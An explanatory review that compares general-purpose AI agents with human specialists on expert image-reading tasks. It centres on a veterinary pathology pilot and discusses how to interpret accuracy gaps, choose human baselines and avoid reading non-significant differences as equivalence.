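# Comparing General-Purpose AI Agents with Human Specialists on Expert Visual Tasks

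## What is being compared, and a pilot study in veterinary pathology

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that takes in images and text, can act for itself, for example by operating a website, and was not trained for one particular profession. Researchers now test such agents on images that people need years of training to read, such as tissue slides, medical scans and photographs of skin. The typical study reports one accuracy figure for the agent and another for a trained person, often from a few dozen cases. Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026), in *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, carried out a small study of this kind in veterinary pathology, the branch of veterinary medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue. They tested two commercial agents on 35 digitised slides of tumours and tumour-like growths from animals. Given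 only the slide, the better agent diagnosed two of the 35 correctly, while a pathologist working from the same slides diagnosed 30 correctly.

The pilot is small, and its agents date from 2025. It is still worth examining in detail because the researchers varied how much information they gave the agents and used off-the-shelf products that any student or veterinarian could have opened in a browser.

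### What a pathologist does with a slide

A slide carries a thin section of tissue, usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. Pathologists traditionally read slides under a microscope, but *DALPHIN* (2026) notes that they increasingly read scans on a screen instead. A scan of the entire slide, called a whole-slide image, can measure up to 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, according to Grashei's *Report Generation in Pathology Using Multimodal Deep Learning Models*. Showing every pixel at once would take about 4,800 full high-definition screens, so the reader has to choose where to look and how closely.

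*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from teaching slides and atlases of human tissue, describes how pathologists make that choice. At low magnification they judge architecture: whether a growth has a clear border, whether it is invading the tissue around it, and in what pattern it grows. At high magnification they judge the cells by the size of the nuclei, the texture of the chromatin (the packed DNA inside them) and the number of cells dividing. They move between the two magnifications until what they see at both is consistent. For example, a well-bordered mass of spindle-shaped cells means little until a close view shows whether the cells look abnormal, and a harmless-looking gland is reassuring only if the wide view shows no invasion.

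The pathologist then puts the findings into words and names the disease. A reader can therefore reach a wrong diagnosis by never looking at the diagnostic part of the slide, by misdescribing it, or by describing it well but naming the wrong disease. The pilot can test the naming step separately from the other two.

### General-purpose agents and models trained for one task

Most AI in pathology does much narrower work than this. Aubreville and colleagues give three examples of tasks on which deep-learning models have matched or beaten experts: spotting dividing cells, outlining cells or tissue, and grading tumours. Developers train each such model on many labelled examples of one task, and it returns one kind of output, such as a count, an outline or a grade. A tumour-grading model therefore cannot suggest what is wrong with a horse's spleen. The surrounding software usually cuts the slide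 into tiles and runs the model on each one, so the model does not select where to look.

An agent has no such fixed output. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a system with its own virtual computer and a visual browser, so it can click, scroll and type on pages designed for people. Its examples are a briefing on client meetings, the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, and a slide deck about competitors. In outline, the model receives a picture of the screen and chooses an action. The browser carries out the action and returns a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished. The tools, the viewer and this control loop make up the agent software, which determines what the model can see and do. On a slide viewer, the model must zoom and drag across the tissue one screenful at a time, as a person would.

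Researchers disagree about how much specialist training still adds. Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, argue that training for a single task or dataset can limit how well a model does on real-world material. They built GIANT, a framework that lets general-purpose models pan and zoom over a whole slide, and reported that it outperformed specialised pathology chat models trained on thousands of slides. *VIPER* (2026), by contrast, concludes that specialist training remains critical for answers that rest on what the image shows. It tested seven general-purpose models, seven models specialised in human pathology and two new ones for veterinary pathology on 1,251 questions about 419 images of rat tissue. The two results need not conflict, since GIANT worked on whole slides and *VIPER* on ready-made images, and the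 two studies tested different specialised models.

Aubreville and colleagues chose general-purpose systems because, in their observation, students and practitioners already use these products as informal sources of medical knowledge. They concede that specialised models might suit the task better.

### How the pilot worked

The 35 cases came from a university's diagnostic archive, where they were part of a panel for teaching students and residents (qualified veterinarians in specialist training). Each case had one whole-slide image of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin. The record also listed the organ, a full written description of the tissue, the diagnosis, and the signalment (the animal's species, breed, age, sex and neuter status). Skin was the most common organ, with 13 cases. Adrenal gland and spleen had four each, and the rest included the eye and the central nervous system.

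The paper reports 35 cases but lists 36 animals (28 dogs, six cats, one guinea pig and one horse). The organ counts add up to 35, and the percentages in the results correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 35, so the error is probably in the species list and does not affect the scores.

Because the panel was for teaching, its cases were interesting and characteristic of their diagnoses, with good image quality. The study states that they do not represent samples in general. Characteristic cases made the answers easier to grade, but every score, including the pathologist's, describes performance on good examples of each disease and may not carry over to routine work.

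One of the two agents was OpenAI's ChatGPT ("ChatGPT 5.0" in the paper), used in agentic mode. The other was Surfer, H Company's web-browsing agent, which runs on the company's publicly available Holo1.5 model. The researchers used both through their ordinary web interfaces and switched off caches and memories where the product allowed. They loaded the slides into a web-based viewer and included hints in the prompt on navigating the slide and the software, because early trials had gone better with such hints.

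Each agent received the cases in batches of three. Larger batches risked exceeding the model's context limit, the amount of text and images it can handle in one session, while single cases would have required repeating the set-up and log-in each time. The project page, *Errare algorithmicum est*, has an example prompt for each version of the task and recordings of both agents working on such batches.

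For every case the agent had to return a structured answer in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. Two fields held the organ and the diagnosis. Thirteen more asked for descriptions, from the shape of the mass and its border with the surrounding tissue down to the number and size of the nucleoli, small bodies inside the cell nucleus. The researchers asked for all this detail partly to give the agent a reason to examine the slide thoroughly. (With only the slide to go on, ChatGPT got most of these descriptions wrong.)

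The study had three prompt conditions, each a fixed package of instructions and case information. In condition A, the agent received the slide alone and had to work out both the organ and the diagnosis. Condition B added the signalment and the organ. In condition C, a board-certified pathologist's written description replaced the slide. The description contained every feature needed to infer the diagnosis. The researchers left the slide out to save time, reasoning that the description covered what it showed.

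Condition C is thus a reading task about pathology, since a person had already examined the images and described them. A score in C measures how well a model gets from a good description to a diagnosis, but not whether it could have produced the description.

The study marked answers against a reference standard, meaning the answer counted as correct for each case and the procedure that produced it. Here, the correct answer was the diagnosis on record, which a board-certified veterinary pathologist had determined. A board-certified pathologist then judged the accuracy of all the agents' answers. This step required some human judgement because the agents wrote their diagnoses in their own words instead of picking from a list.

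A second board-certified pathologist supplied the human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same cases, for comparison with the agent's score. This pathologist counts as a specialist in such comparisons because board certification is a formal credential in the field, which students and residents lack. The specialist read the slides on two occasions, with the same limited information that the agents had in conditions A and B. The specialist did not diagnose from the written descriptions, so condition C has no human baseline.

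### What the agents and the pathologist got right

The paper prints percentages. The counts below follow from them and from the total of 35 cases.

| | A: slide only | B: slide, signalment and organ | C: written description, no slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ChatGPT | 2 (5.7%) | 10 (28.6%) | 24 (68.6%) |
| Diagnosis, Surfer | 1 (2.9%) | 3 (8.6%) | 24 (68.6%) |
| Diagnosis, pathologist | 30 (85.7%) | 31 (88.6%) | no reading |
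| Organ, ChatGPT | 10 (28.6%) | 35 (100%) | 35 (100%) |
| Organ, Surfer | 4 (11.4%) | 34 (97.1%) | 34 (97.1%) |
| Organ, pathologist | 32 (91.4%) | organ given | no reading |

The accuracy gap is the specialist's share of correct answers minus the agent's, on the same cases. For ChatGPT, it is (30 − 2) / 35, or 80 percentage points, in condition A and (31 − 10) / 35, or 60 points, in condition B. The gap shrank because ChatGPT got eight more cases right with the added information, while the pathologist got one more. Surfer's gap fell only from 83 points to 80. With only 35 cases, a single answer shifts a score by 2.9 points and the margins of error are wide, though hardly wide enough to account for a gap of 28 cases.

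An accuracy gap can't be calculated for condition C, because the pathologist read tissue and the agents read a colleague's notes on it. The 20-point difference between the agents' 68.6% and the pathologist's 88.6% therefore compares results from different tasks. It is not known how many of the 35 cases a pathologist would name correctly from the notes alone. The number could be higher than 31, given that the notes were complete, or lower, if the pathologist relies on things in the image that the notes leave out.

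Surfer trailed ChatGPT by seven cases in condition B, where both had to work from a slide, but matched its total in condition C, where they received the evidence as text.

The organ scores are informative mainly in condition A, where the agent had to recognise the tissue. ChatGPT failed to do so in 25 of 35 cases and Surfer in 31, while the pathologist missed three. ChatGPT identified ten organs but made only two correct diagnoses, so it named the wrong disease in at least eight of the cases where it had recognised the organ. The prompt stated the organ in B and the description did in C, so the near-perfect organ scores there mostly show that the agents copied it into the right field. Surfer got the organ wrong once in B and once in C.

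"Correct" in the table means a fully correct diagnosis. The grader separately recorded answers that were wrong only about the tumour's subtype or its "dignity", pathologists' term for whether it is benign or malignant.

Aubreville and colleagues mainly wanted to explore the feasibility and qualitative behaviour of general-purpose agents on a highly specialised task, rather than to rank AI systems. To their knowledge, nobody had tried commercially available tools on this task before. Both agents could operate the slide viewer and complete the task without major obstacles, so the approach was feasible in that narrow sense. They advise against automating pathology reports in real clinics but propose the task as a benchmark for agents. A benchmark has to meet a stricter standard than a feasibility study, because its scores must mean the same thing for every agent.

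### How old the agents are, and what has followed

The pilot's tests probably took place in the late summer or autumn of 2025. OpenAI launched the agent mode on 17 July and GPT-5 in August, and the pilot's reference list records a visit to the Holo1.5 web page on 12 October. The paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of BVM, a German conference on medical image computing. DFKI's *German Conference on Medical Image Computing (BVM) in Lübeck* lists the conference dates as 15 to 17 March. OpenAI now marks its launch post for the agent as outdated.

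It is not certain which model the pilot tested. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent at launch as a new model in the same family as o3, the company's earlier reasoning model. The label "ChatGPT 5.0" may therefore refer to the product version shown on the screen rather than the model operating the agent. OpenAI could also have replaced the model between the July launch and the tests. This makes the experiment harder to repeat, because a consumer product can change without its name changing.

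Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 35 cases with agents from late 2026. The closest study in veterinary pathology is *Generative AI in Veterinary Pathology* (Di Napoli, Zumbo and colleagues, 2026), from Naples, which tested a model based on GPT-5 on 51 skin tumours from dogs. A pathologist selected 20 representative image fields for each case, half at 20× magnification and half at 40×, and the model could also use photographs of the tumour and smears of its cells. Two pathologists reviewed each case independently, without seeing the model's output, and then agreed on a reference diagnosis. The model's final diagnosis was fully correct in 34 cases (66.7%) and partly correct in another 12, usually because it identified the right family of tumour but not the exact type.

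That is more than twice ChatGPT's score in condition B of the pilot, though the two models are of about the same generation. The preselected fields are an obvious possible cause, but the Naples model also had more kinds of evidence and was tested on one organ in one species. The study also had no separate human baseline, so it provides no accuracy gap between AI and humans to compare with the pilot's.

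The closest evidence for newer models comes from human tissue. Zhang and colleagues tested four proprietary models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on 436 teaching cases with a median of five fields each. When asked for a diagnosis in their own words, the models named the exact disease in 30.3% to 60.6% of cases. The benchmark supplies the fields ready-made so that navigation and slide size cannot cause failures. A pathologist also chose the views beforehand in the Naples study, so neither study shows how a newer agent would do if it had to find them on a whole slide by itself.

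## Three readings of a large accuracy gap

In the veterinary pilot, the better agent trailed the pathologist by 80 percentage points when both had only the slide. A gap that large has three main readings. The perception reading is that the models cannot detect what a specialist sees. The test-conditions reading is that something about the test kept the models from performing as well as they could. The baseline reading is that neither conclusion follows until researchers have properly measured human performance. A gap can have several causes at once, so the dispute is largely about how much each one explains.

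### The perception reading

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five AI models on 50 difficult radiology images. The best model scored 30%, while board-certified radiologists scored 83%. The researchers sorted the models' errors by reading their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before answering. They classed an error as perceptual if the model missed a visible finding, reported one that was not there, or put a real finding in the wrong place. One image showed a ureterocele, in which the lower end of the tube from the kidney balloons into the bladder. GPT-5 missed the ballooning, although radiologists could see it clearly. It then reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.

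Because missed findings were so common, Datta and colleagues suspect "fundamental limitations" in how current models handle medical images, which greater scale or more reasoning alone may not fix. Their test gives some support to the point about reasoning, since raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high made its answers take six times as long but increased its accuracy only from 25% to 26%. One would expect this if the model never detected the finding, because more reasoning would not supply the missing visual information.

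The traces are weaker evidence than the scores. A model can detect a feature without mentioning it, or write a justification that has little to do with its answer. Datta and colleagues describe the patterns they found as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. Some errors also occurred in interpreting a feature after the model had detected it. In an image of a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade, GPT-5 noted the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder itself.

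An experiment can separate seeing from other skills more cleanly. In *ABRA*, Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026) had ten models operate a working radiology viewer through software tools. One task was to find and outline an abnormality on a CT scan. In the ordinary version, the models could fetch the images. In the other, they had no access to the images, and a simulated detector supplied the finding. In the ordinary version, the models scored at least 89% for operating the tools but 0% to 25% for the result. With the detector, they scored 69% to 100% for the result. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that perception, not tool use, was the bottleneck.

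This is probably the best evidence for the perception reading, but the agents could outline the abnormality without seeing the scan, so the detector must have given them its location as well as recognising it. A low score in the ordinary version could therefore be partly due to failures to search the right part of the scan or to turn a visible shape into coordinates.

Aubreville and colleagues similarly suggest that the hardest part of the task in their pilot may have been searching the slide for diagnostic features, then extracting and describing them. They argue that models' training data probably includes few examples of pathologists working through a slide but plenty of scientific text linking descriptions to diagnoses. Their hypothesis covers both navigating the slide and perceiving its features, so it only partly supports the perception reading.

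### The test-conditions reading

The main argument for this reading comes from psychology. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A system can perform badly even when it has the relevant knowledge. For example, babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about where they will land, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them objects floating without support, a test that needs no hand control, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised.

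Firestone argues that comparisons between humans and machines need the same care. Researchers can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one of Firestone's examples, image classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People, who could describe the patterns however they liked, saw only bars and swirls. The difference looked like evidence that machines see very differently from people, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.

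Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found a case where aligning the conditions removed a difference between people and machines. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. Between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average, while machine recognition on the same crops fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the machines lacked, but they had picked the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues let a neural network find its own smallest recognisable crops, its recognition fell by 0.99.

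Aligning conditions is one of their five checks. They also advise researchers to:

- isolate the property they want to compare, since humans and machines differ in many ways at once
- distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires
- test whether a result holds for other tasks and images
- watch for human bias in the design of the experiment and in its interpretation.

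Distinguishing performance from competence does not always work in the machine's favour. Firestone thought one difference between people and machines survived every fairness check. Nine neural networks had performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same, and on one such problem the best of them was still near chance after a million training examples, whereas people needed six. Yet Funke and colleagues trained a larger, standard network on 28,000 images and got high accuracy on all such problems. Firestone knew of this result and called the method inefficient. Funke and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of seeing to the task, so comparing the number of examples is also unfair. At a minimum, the episode shows that an apparent limit of a class of systems may be a limit only of the particular models tested.

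Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. In one of their examples, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When another researcher then put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

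Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and language tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of agents. It varied five parts of an agent's set-up on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. Guidance on how to do the task affected the agent's score more than the time it had (5 to 20 minutes) or the size of its model (35 to 397 billion parameters). These coding tasks required the agent to run other people's specialist software, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reading slides. Still, the study shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on choices made by the person running it.

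The pilot's batches of three slides may have been a constraint of this sort, since the paper reports no similar limit for the pathologist. Nobody has tested whether the agent would have done better with one case at a time.

Results from radiology also suggest that the gap depends on the test. Morton reports in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* that the best model matched expert radiologists on questions from the Radiological Society of North America. According to Datta and colleagues, that model was OpenAI's o1, which is older than GPT-5. They take the contrast with their own results as a sign that exam-style questions overstate the models' ability. On the test-conditions reading, their own format could be the unrepresentative one. The contrast can't show which explanation is right because the tests differed in both format and case difficulty.

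The test-conditions reading can excuse any failure, because there is always another constraint to blame. Firestone answers that each fair test leaves less room for this excuse, so a gap that remains after several fair tests is more likely to reflect a real lack of ability. Someone who blames the test should say which constraint mattered and remove it, and someone who blames the model should show that the obvious constraints have been tested.

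### The baseline reading

An accuracy gap is the difference between a machine's score and a human's, and researchers usually put much more work into measuring the machine's. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that critics have examined machine performance closely but have rarely applied the same scepticism to how researchers select and score the humans. Buckner calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

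Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and argue that most human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" model performance. The same argument applies to claims that humans outperform models. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) had already proposed standards for the human half of such studies in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*.

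Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much viewing conditions alone change a human baseline. They asked 153 people questions about images from ten AI benchmarks. People got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat the people who could search at their own pace.

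People can also face constraints that models don't. Kang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the questions that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong came from three benchmarks, which made up less than a third of the test. These benchmarks include small targets in large images, and the researchers suggest that people may have been unable to make out such details on a fixed-size screen. One of the three, V\*, had a published human score of almost 99%, while participants in *HumanVQA* reached 61% at best. The comparison is rough, because *HumanVQA* used a sample of the questions and changed the answer format, but it leaves little doubt that human accuracy on a benchmark can vary between studies.

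For the pilot, the baseline reading is more convincing as a warning about precision than as an explanation of the whole gap. A 24-point shift is large enough to reverse many published comparisons but not to close an 80-point gap, and it came from people who were recruited without regard to specialist training and answered general questions. But the gap between ChatGPT and a typical veterinary pathologist could still be noticeably smaller or larger than 80 points, because the human figure came from a single pathologist. Such imprecision matters more as models improve and gaps shrink.

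### The objection to solo contests

Some would say that all three readings address the wrong question. In a clinic, a specialist would use the agent as a tool, so researchers should compare specialists working with and without it. A low-scoring agent could still help if it catches what specialists tend to miss, and a high-scoring one could do harm if its mistakes are persuasive. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes such research, in which radiologists detected more brain aneurysms when they worked with an AI algorithm. However, a study that only measures doctors while they use the tool would miss any change in how they perform without it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection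 rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%.

The objection is right about supervised use, but many people use these systems with no specialist present. Datta and colleagues mention patients who upload their scans to chatbots and sometimes trust the answer over a consultation, though their evidence for this is anecdotal. They also surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use of consumer AI apps for difficult images. A patient or student who can't check the answer relies on the agent's accuracy without a specialist, so that figure is still worth measuring.

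### What each reading predicts

None of these authors has set out predictions for a test like the pilot, but their arguments imply some.

| Change to the test | Perception reading | Test-conditions reading | Baseline reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent software | Smoother use of the viewer, few extra diagnoses | Many extra diagnoses | Hard to interpret unless specialists also work under known viewing conditions |
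| A written description in place of the slide | Large rise in the agent's score | Large rise in the agent's score | No valid gap until specialists work from the description too |
| More cases | Similar gap, smaller margin of error | Similar gap, smaller margin of error | Still uncertain until more specialists take part |
| A newer model in the same test | Little change unless its vision has improved | Much of the gap remains unless the model copes better with the constraints | A new agent score against the same doubtful human score |

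The pilot has already tried the written description, and both agents' scores rose to 24 of 35. That result fits the perception reading and the test-conditions reading equally well, because the description spared the agents from having to see the tissue, steer the viewer and fit the images of three slides into one session. A better test would give the agent the diagnostic parts of the slide as images, with no description. If its score stayed low, perception would be the likelier cause. If its score rose to about the level of the written condition, the agent probably had trouble finding those parts. The Naples study of dog skin tumours used preselected images, but of different cases, so it can't replace this test.

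The evidence conflicts on whether better software would help. The agents in *ABRA* handled their viewer well and still failed at the task, as the perception reading would predict, but the success of general-purpose models with the GIANT framework suggests that software can matter a great deal. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent to check its answer hardly changed how much it checked, whereas giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially. A viewer that recorded which areas the agent had not yet opened might therefore have done more for thoroughness than the pilot's long list of requested descriptions.

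*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) repeated an earlier radiology test on a newer model, using the same 50 cases and the same prompt. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, compared with 30% for the best earlier model. Because the cases and prompt had not changed, the improvement is evidence against attributing the whole gap to test conditions. It also weakens the case for a fundamental limit in current designs, although Google may have changed more than the model's scale or reasoning. The perception reading is most plausible in a modest form, which is that the models of mid-2025 perceived medical images poorly and later ones perceive them better.

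Testing more cases would not by itself show whether the gap comes from perception or from the test conditions, because a handicap that affects every case does not average out.

### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions that researchers can investigate:

- Would other specialists, working as they normally do, have scored about the same as the ones in the study?
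- Did the agent and the specialist have the same information and instructions, and did each have what it needed to do the task?
- When the agent missed a finding, had it opened that part of the image at all?
- Would the gap be as large on routine cases, or under a scoring rule that gave credit for near misses or for declining to answer?
- Is the gap larger than chance could produce with so few cases and readers?

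## Who should stand for the human expert

The size of the accuracy gap between an AI and a human expert depends on which expert is tested. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025) had 11 board-certified veterinary radiologists report on X-ray studies of dogs and cats. Each radiologist read about 25 of the 50 studies, and a commercial program processed all 50. The program was trained for small-animal X-rays and was not a general-purpose agent, but the choice of expert would affect a comparison with one in the same way. The program classified findings as normal or abnormal with 90.2% accuracy, while the radiologists ranged from 82.2% to 91.0%, with a median of 87.5%. A study with a single radiologist could therefore have found the program 0.8 points behind, 2.7 points ahead or 8.0 points ahead, depending on whether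 that radiologist was the best, the median or the least accurate of the 11.

### The typical reader, the best reader and the panel

To compare an agent with a typical specialist, researchers need the average or median score of several specialists. Testing whether the agent beats the best specialist is harder, because the top scorer among 11 people probably got there partly by luck. Researchers would have to identify the best specialist on one set of cases and then compare that person with the agent on another set.

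Which expert is best also depends on the measure. The least accurate radiologist in the study by Ndiaye and colleagues caught the largest share of the abnormalities (94.8%) but raised the most false alarms. About 84% of the findings were normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have been more accurate than this radiologist while missing every abnormality in the animals.

A panel of specialists is usually harder to beat than any one of its members. Suppose three specialists each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and make mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.85³, or 61.4%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 32.5%), which gives 93.9%. Real specialists tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the true gain is smaller. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based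 radiography*, had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays and found that majority votes by panels of three were more reproducible than individual readings for all six findings studied. But most patients' images are read by one specialist, so an agent that loses to a panel may still match the care those patients would have received.

The result also depends on the human's level of training. On the difficult radiology cases of Datta and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher than the trainees but 32 points below the board-certified radiologists. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. The most useful comparison is usually with the person whose judgement the agent would replace, who may be a generalist or a student.

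A credential is easy to check, and it keeps researchers from choosing their experts by results. But having once passed an examination is limited evidence of how well someone reads a particular organ today. All 11 veterinary radiologists were board-certified, yet their accuracy varied by almost nine points. Researchers could instead require a minimum score on a separate set of cases, but the baseline would then describe people who do well on such tests rather than the profession as a whole.

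### Pay, time and effort

A human score also depends on how hard people try. A specialist who reads slides for a study unpaid in the evening has less reason to spend time on a difficult one than a specialist whose diagnosis decides an animal's treatment. Payment per case rewards speed, unlike hourly payment. Researchers who recruit the general public often guard against carelessness with attention checks, which are questions that anyone paying attention will get right. Among the 100 online participants in the main study by Kang and colleagues, 84 passed all eight checks, and the rest failed one or two. Researchers who recruit specialists tend to rely on their credentials instead of using such checks.

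Readers of a published comparison can rarely judge any of this. Wei and colleagues' complaint that human baselines are poorly documented also applies to visual tests. Kang and colleagues examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Nobody can repeat the studies without the missing details, though Kang and colleagues point out that the omissions do not prove the studies were careless.

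*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, has a short list of requirements that would suit visual tasks equally well. It asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them
- what resources the participants could use and under what conditions they worked
- how the human test differed from the AI's test
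- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what the reader should compare the AI's score with instead.

The display also matters for visual tasks. Kang and colleagues recommend that researchers either let people zoom in on small details or label the human score as limited by the screen.

### Pathologists at three levels of expertise

*DALPHIN* compared AI models with pathologists with different levels of experience on human tissue. Fourteen board-certified pathologists and two residents selected 300 cases from six institutions in six countries. The cases covered 130 diagnoses in 14 subspecialties, including breast and kidney pathology. For each question, the contributing pathologist chose up to four close-up regions, which the models and human readers saw with a low-resolution overview, so neither had to search a slide.

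The 31 human readers came from ten countries and included 24 board-certified pathologists and seven residents. The researchers defined expertise separately for each subspecialty:

- An expert had more than ten years of experience in the subspecialty and the recognition of peers, for example as someone to whom other doctors send cases for a second opinion.
- A semi-expert worked in the subspecialty routinely but lacked the years, the recognition or both.
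- A non-expert was a resident, or a board-certified pathologist who had finished training within the past five years and did not routinely work in the subspecialty.

The models answered all 300 cases. Having people at every level of expertise do the same would have taken too many hours, so one expert and three non-experts read a subset of 115, and two semi-experts read 60 of those. Readers had unlimited time and could consult textbooks and articles, but not AI tools. Where several people had read the same case, the researchers picked one reader at random for each question, calculated the score, and averaged the scores over 1,000 such draws. The non-expert score therefore represents a typical individual rather than a group vote.

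Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were general-purpose and were tested in September 2025. The third, PathChat+, was a pathology model, and its own developers ran it on the benchmark. The scores below come from the 115-case subset, or from the cases in it to which the question applied.

| Task and number of cases | Expert | Non-expert | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
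| Name the organ (101), score with partial credit | 0.948 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.438 |
| Is it a neoplasm? (115), F1 | 0.969 | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.809 |
| Benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant (78), kappa | 0.775 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.377 |
| Name the lesion (115), text similarity | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Multiple-choice question (115), accuracy | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.783 |
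| Free-response question (105), text similarity | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Each row has its own scale, so numbers can be compared only within a row. A neoplasm is an abnormal new growth of tissue. F1 combines the share of real neoplasms that a reader found with the share of the reader's "neoplasm" answers that were right. Kappa measures agreement with the reference answers beyond what chance would produce. Text similarity is a computed estimate of how close an answer is in meaning to the reference.

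Among the general-purpose models, Gemini recognised almost every neoplasm but correctly ruled one out in only half of the cases that had none. GPT-5 correctly ruled one out in 86% of those cases but missed more than a quarter of the neoplasms. Across the full set of 300 cases, GPT-5 also classified about a third of the malignant growths as benign.

PathChat+ came closest to the experts at naming the lesion. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored six points below the experts but almost three points above the non-experts, so whether it outperformed humans depends on which group it is compared with.

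The expert column also has weaknesses. Only one expert read each case, so in some subspecialties "expert level" may reflect one person's performance. The column doesn't represent any actual doctor either, since nobody is an expert in all 14 fields. According to the paper's list of contributions, seven of the 31 readers also supplied cases, and the methods section does not include whether the researchers prevented them from reading their own.

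### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

The main result of *DALPHIN* is that PathChat+ showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in four of the six tasks, Gemini in two and GPT-5 in one. This does not show that PathChat+ was as good as an expert in those four tasks.

The researchers tested each difference by randomly swapping the model's and the experts' answers, case by case, 1,000 times. If the swaps often produced a difference larger than the real one, they called the real one non-significant. With few cases, random swaps can produce large differences, so even a large real difference may be non-significant. Gemini's kappa for benign and malignant growths was 0.620, well below the experts' 0.775 and also below the non-experts' 0.645. Yet this is one of the two tasks on which Gemini did not differ significantly from the experts, because only 78 cases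 contributed to it.

On the neoplasm question, PathChat+ did not differ significantly from the experts or from the non-experts. A non-significant difference does not establish equal ability. If it did, the experts and non-experts would have to be equally good as well.

Showing that two readers are equivalent takes a different procedure. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole plausible range of the true difference lies within it. A non-inferiority test checks only that the new reader or method is not worse by more than the margin. *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021) describes using this test to check whether pathologists diagnose as well from a screen as from a microscope. On the multiple-choice questions, PathChat+ answered 88 of the 115 correctly and the experts 97, a shortfall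 of 7.8 percentage points. With a margin of five points, PathChat+ could not have passed a non-inferiority test, even though its shortfall was "not significant".

Ndiaye and colleagues found no significant difference between their program and the best radiologist, and took this as a sign that the program was no less accurate. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to this inference in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on the study of the same name. They argue that with 50 cases, the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

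*DALPHIN* also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, which makes it more likely that some of the significant differences arose by chance. The count of tasks at "expert level" could therefore be too high or too low.

### Who decides the right answer

The strongest reference standard comes from evidence that neither the AI agents nor the specialists being compared produced. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* counted a mammogram as showing cancer if pathology had confirmed the cancer, and as clear if the woman's follow-up was normal for two years, without using any radiologist's opinion of the mammogram.

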